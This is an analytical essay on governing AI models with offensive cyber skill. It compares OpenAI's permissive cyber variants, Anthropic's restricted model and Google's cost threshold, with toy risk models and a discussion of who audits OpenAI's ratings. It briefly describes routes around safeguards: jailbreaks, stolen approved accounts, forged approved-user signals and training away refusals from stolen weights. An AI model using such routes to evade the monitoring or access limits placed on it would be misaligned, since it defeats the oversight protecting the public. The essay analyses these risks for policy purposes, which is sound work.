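The framework uses tools from 2021 as the baseline for selecting which risks to track. In an invented example, an attacker has a 5% chance of finding a usable flaw in a router with 2021 tools, 20% with the best downloadable model, 55% with a hosted general model and 60% with its permissive variant. The total gain over 2021 tools is 55 percentage points, but the variant adds only five of them, so withdrawing it would leave most of the danger in place.

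For binary analysis, the first bracket may be small on some tasks and large on others. GPT-5.6-Cyber was barely better than Sol on SRE Bench. But a general model that refuses to work on firmware is little help to an attacker, so the permissive variant could help far more even if it is no more skilled.

Who benefits depends largely on whose program it is. Malware authors already have the source code of their malware, so a model that recovers it from the binary mainly helps defenders, though malware authors could use the same model to study a security product they want to evade. With commercial software, only the manufacturer has the source code, so better binary analysis helps customers and independent researchers, but also intruders. Usually only the manufacturer can issue a fix for everyone.

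Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports a broader argument by Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can. A company must ensure that an automated repair doesn't stop production, while an intruder can usually tolerate a failed attempt. The same gain in technical skill therefore helps attackers more in practice. But in September, after software makers had issued patches at record rates for months, nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

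By late November, the NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, using ready-made hacking software with either cheap open models or commercial ones accessed through illegal resellers. The evidence so far is therefore of ordinary attacks becoming cheaper and faster, and a rating based on zero-day exploits is of little use in assessing them.

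Speed of repair can matter as much as speed of discovery. If a model finds flaws at a steady rate λ and each stays open for an average time W, the number open at any moment settles at

N = λW.

At 50 new flaws a month, a product that receives fixes within a month has about 50 open flaws, while a device that receives them after two years has about 1,200. The Linux kernel gets fixes quickly, but many routers that run Linux get them slowly. The kernel's developers fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in October, according to a speech by the NCSC's chief executive reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

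Reverse engineering also makes a slow patch rollout more dangerous. When a manufacturer publishes a corrected file, anyone can compare it with the old one and see which instructions changed, as Kolsek did with Equation Editor. A model can do this quickly and then look for a way to exploit the flaw on devices that haven't received the fix.

OpenAI can suspend an account or retire a hosted model, which nobody can do with open weights that people have already downloaded, but it can't take back an exploit or a precise description of a flaw. Withdrawing a model therefore protects against future searches more than against the results of past ones. This is hardly a concern in malware analysis, because a leaked explanation of a malicious program does little harm, but a leaked list of unfixed flaws in medical devices could be dangerous for years.

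### How Anthropic and Google draw the line

Anthropic took a different approach with Claude Mythos Preview, restricting an entire general model to selected organisations instead of offering everyone a guarded model and a few customers a permissive variant. Outsiders can't jailbreak a model they can't send requests to, but they also can't use it for work unrelated to security.

Restricting one company's model offers protection only until another company's model catches up. The Decoder reported that within weeks the UK institute found GPT-5.5 about as good at cyberattacks as Anthropic's restricted model. OpenAI offers GPT-5.5 to the public, so keeping this level of skill from attackers then depended partly on OpenAI's safeguards, which Anthropic did not control.

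With Astra, OpenAI released the general model widely but at first limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers. It accepted that the safeguards would interrupt more legitimate work than it wanted in the long run. Someone analysing firmware may find this much like Anthropic's restriction, although they can still use the model for other tasks.

An early 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set one of its cyber thresholds at the point where a model helps significantly with high-impact attacks and cuts their overall cost by a factor of ten or more. This threshold depends on how much attackers gain from using the model, whereas OpenAI's Critical level depends on what the model can do without a person.

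The difference matters for a model specialised in binaries. Suppose that reverse engineering makes up a share r of an attack's cost, and a model makes that part k times cheaper. The whole attack becomes cheaper by a factor of

F = 1 / (1 − r + r/k).

If reverse engineering makes up 30% of the cost (r = 30%), making it free cuts the total by a factor of only about 1.4. A tenfold cut from cheaper reverse engineering alone would require r to be at least 90%. A narrow decompilation model would therefore rarely cross a tenfold threshold, while a general agent that also writes the exploit and carries out the attack might. Costs can also fall tenfold while people still direct the work, before a model meets OpenAI's conditions for Critical.

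### A separate variant or one general model

OpenAI can test a separate variant, limit it to certain customers, monitor them closely and switch it off without affecting anyone else. The general model can keep its refusals, and the millions of people who don't ask for exploits can use it without being vetted.

Limiting a model to a small number of users can offset the risk of making it very permissive. Suppose a public model and a restricted variant are equally skilled. The public model has 1,000 malicious users, but its safeguards let only 1% of them, or ten, get serious help. The restricted variant has five malicious users and helps 90% of them, for an expected total of 4.5. If attackers steal 20 more accounts, that total rises to 22.5, and the variant becomes the greater risk.

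A jailbreak that works for everyone would reverse the comparison again, since most of the public model's 1,000 malicious users could then get help. The main argument against relying on a separate variant is that the base model has most of the skill and the most users. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. The improvement is large, but an attacker may have many tries, and OpenAI has to rely on its outside monitors to catch the requests that Astra doesn't refuse.

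Fine-tuning a separate variant can also weaken safeguards in other areas, so each variant needs its own tests for honesty and for staying within scope. Anyone who stole a variant's weights would have a model that already complies with dangerous requests. This added risk is probably modest, because someone with the general model's weights could train away many of its refusals.

OpenAI trained Astra to refuse requests more readily from users the company has flagged as high-risk. A similar mechanism could make one general model more permissive for approved users, so OpenAI would not have to test and store separate weights. But the model would then rely on a signal to identify approved users, which attackers could try to forge, and a mistake could expose the permissive behaviour to a much larger group.

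On balance, a specialised variant is easier to govern as a product, particularly for work that few people need, such as exploiting firmware. But it cannot replace strict control of the general model once that model is itself rated Critical. A rule covering only models sold for cybersecurity would have missed GPT-6 Astra, the first model OpenAI rated Critical.

### Who checks OpenAI's rating

OpenAI has a financial interest in the outcome of its own assessment, because a high rating can delay a product. Under the framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and makes the final decision, with or without the group's agreement. A board committee can review decisions and the full board can reverse them, but both are part of the company.

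OpenAI announced before release that Astra might be rated Critical, and it delayed the model. This is some evidence that its rating process can produce results that are inconvenient for the company. But OpenAI could also benefit from being seen to have such a powerful model, so a high rating doesn't prove that the process is neutral. A rating that was too low would be more worrying, and only tests by others are likely to reveal it.

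Published system cards make some of those checks possible. The Astra card describes the test conditions, acknowledges that memory may have inflated the ExploitBench score, and reports Irregular's failures as well as its successes. OpenAI also revised parts of the card after publication and listed the changes. Outsiders still can't verify OpenAI's account of the browser and operating system break-ins, because the company withholds the product names. It has good reason to do so while people may be using unpatched versions.

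The UK institute is the stronger check, because it is a government body and designed its own network. But its Zero Energy results came out almost three months after the public began using Astra, too late to inform the decision to release the model, though they could still support the rating. The framework lets OpenAI judge when a model warrants outside evaluation, and requires it only when "available and feasible".

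OpenAI reports incidents during outside tests by both the institute and Irregular. The institute had deliberately given agents internet access to make the test realistic, while Irregular had meant to keep them offline but misconfigured the environment. OpenAI now recommends security controls to its testing partners. This is sensible, though a fully isolated test may show less about what an attacker could do.

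Because the institute tested Astra with its safeguards switched off, the results support OpenAI's judgment that the model is dangerous without protection, but not its judgment that the protection is good enough for release. To check that, outsiders would have to attack the complete public system over a long period. For the Cyber variants, they would also have to try to obtain approved accounts and see how quickly OpenAI noticed the misuse.
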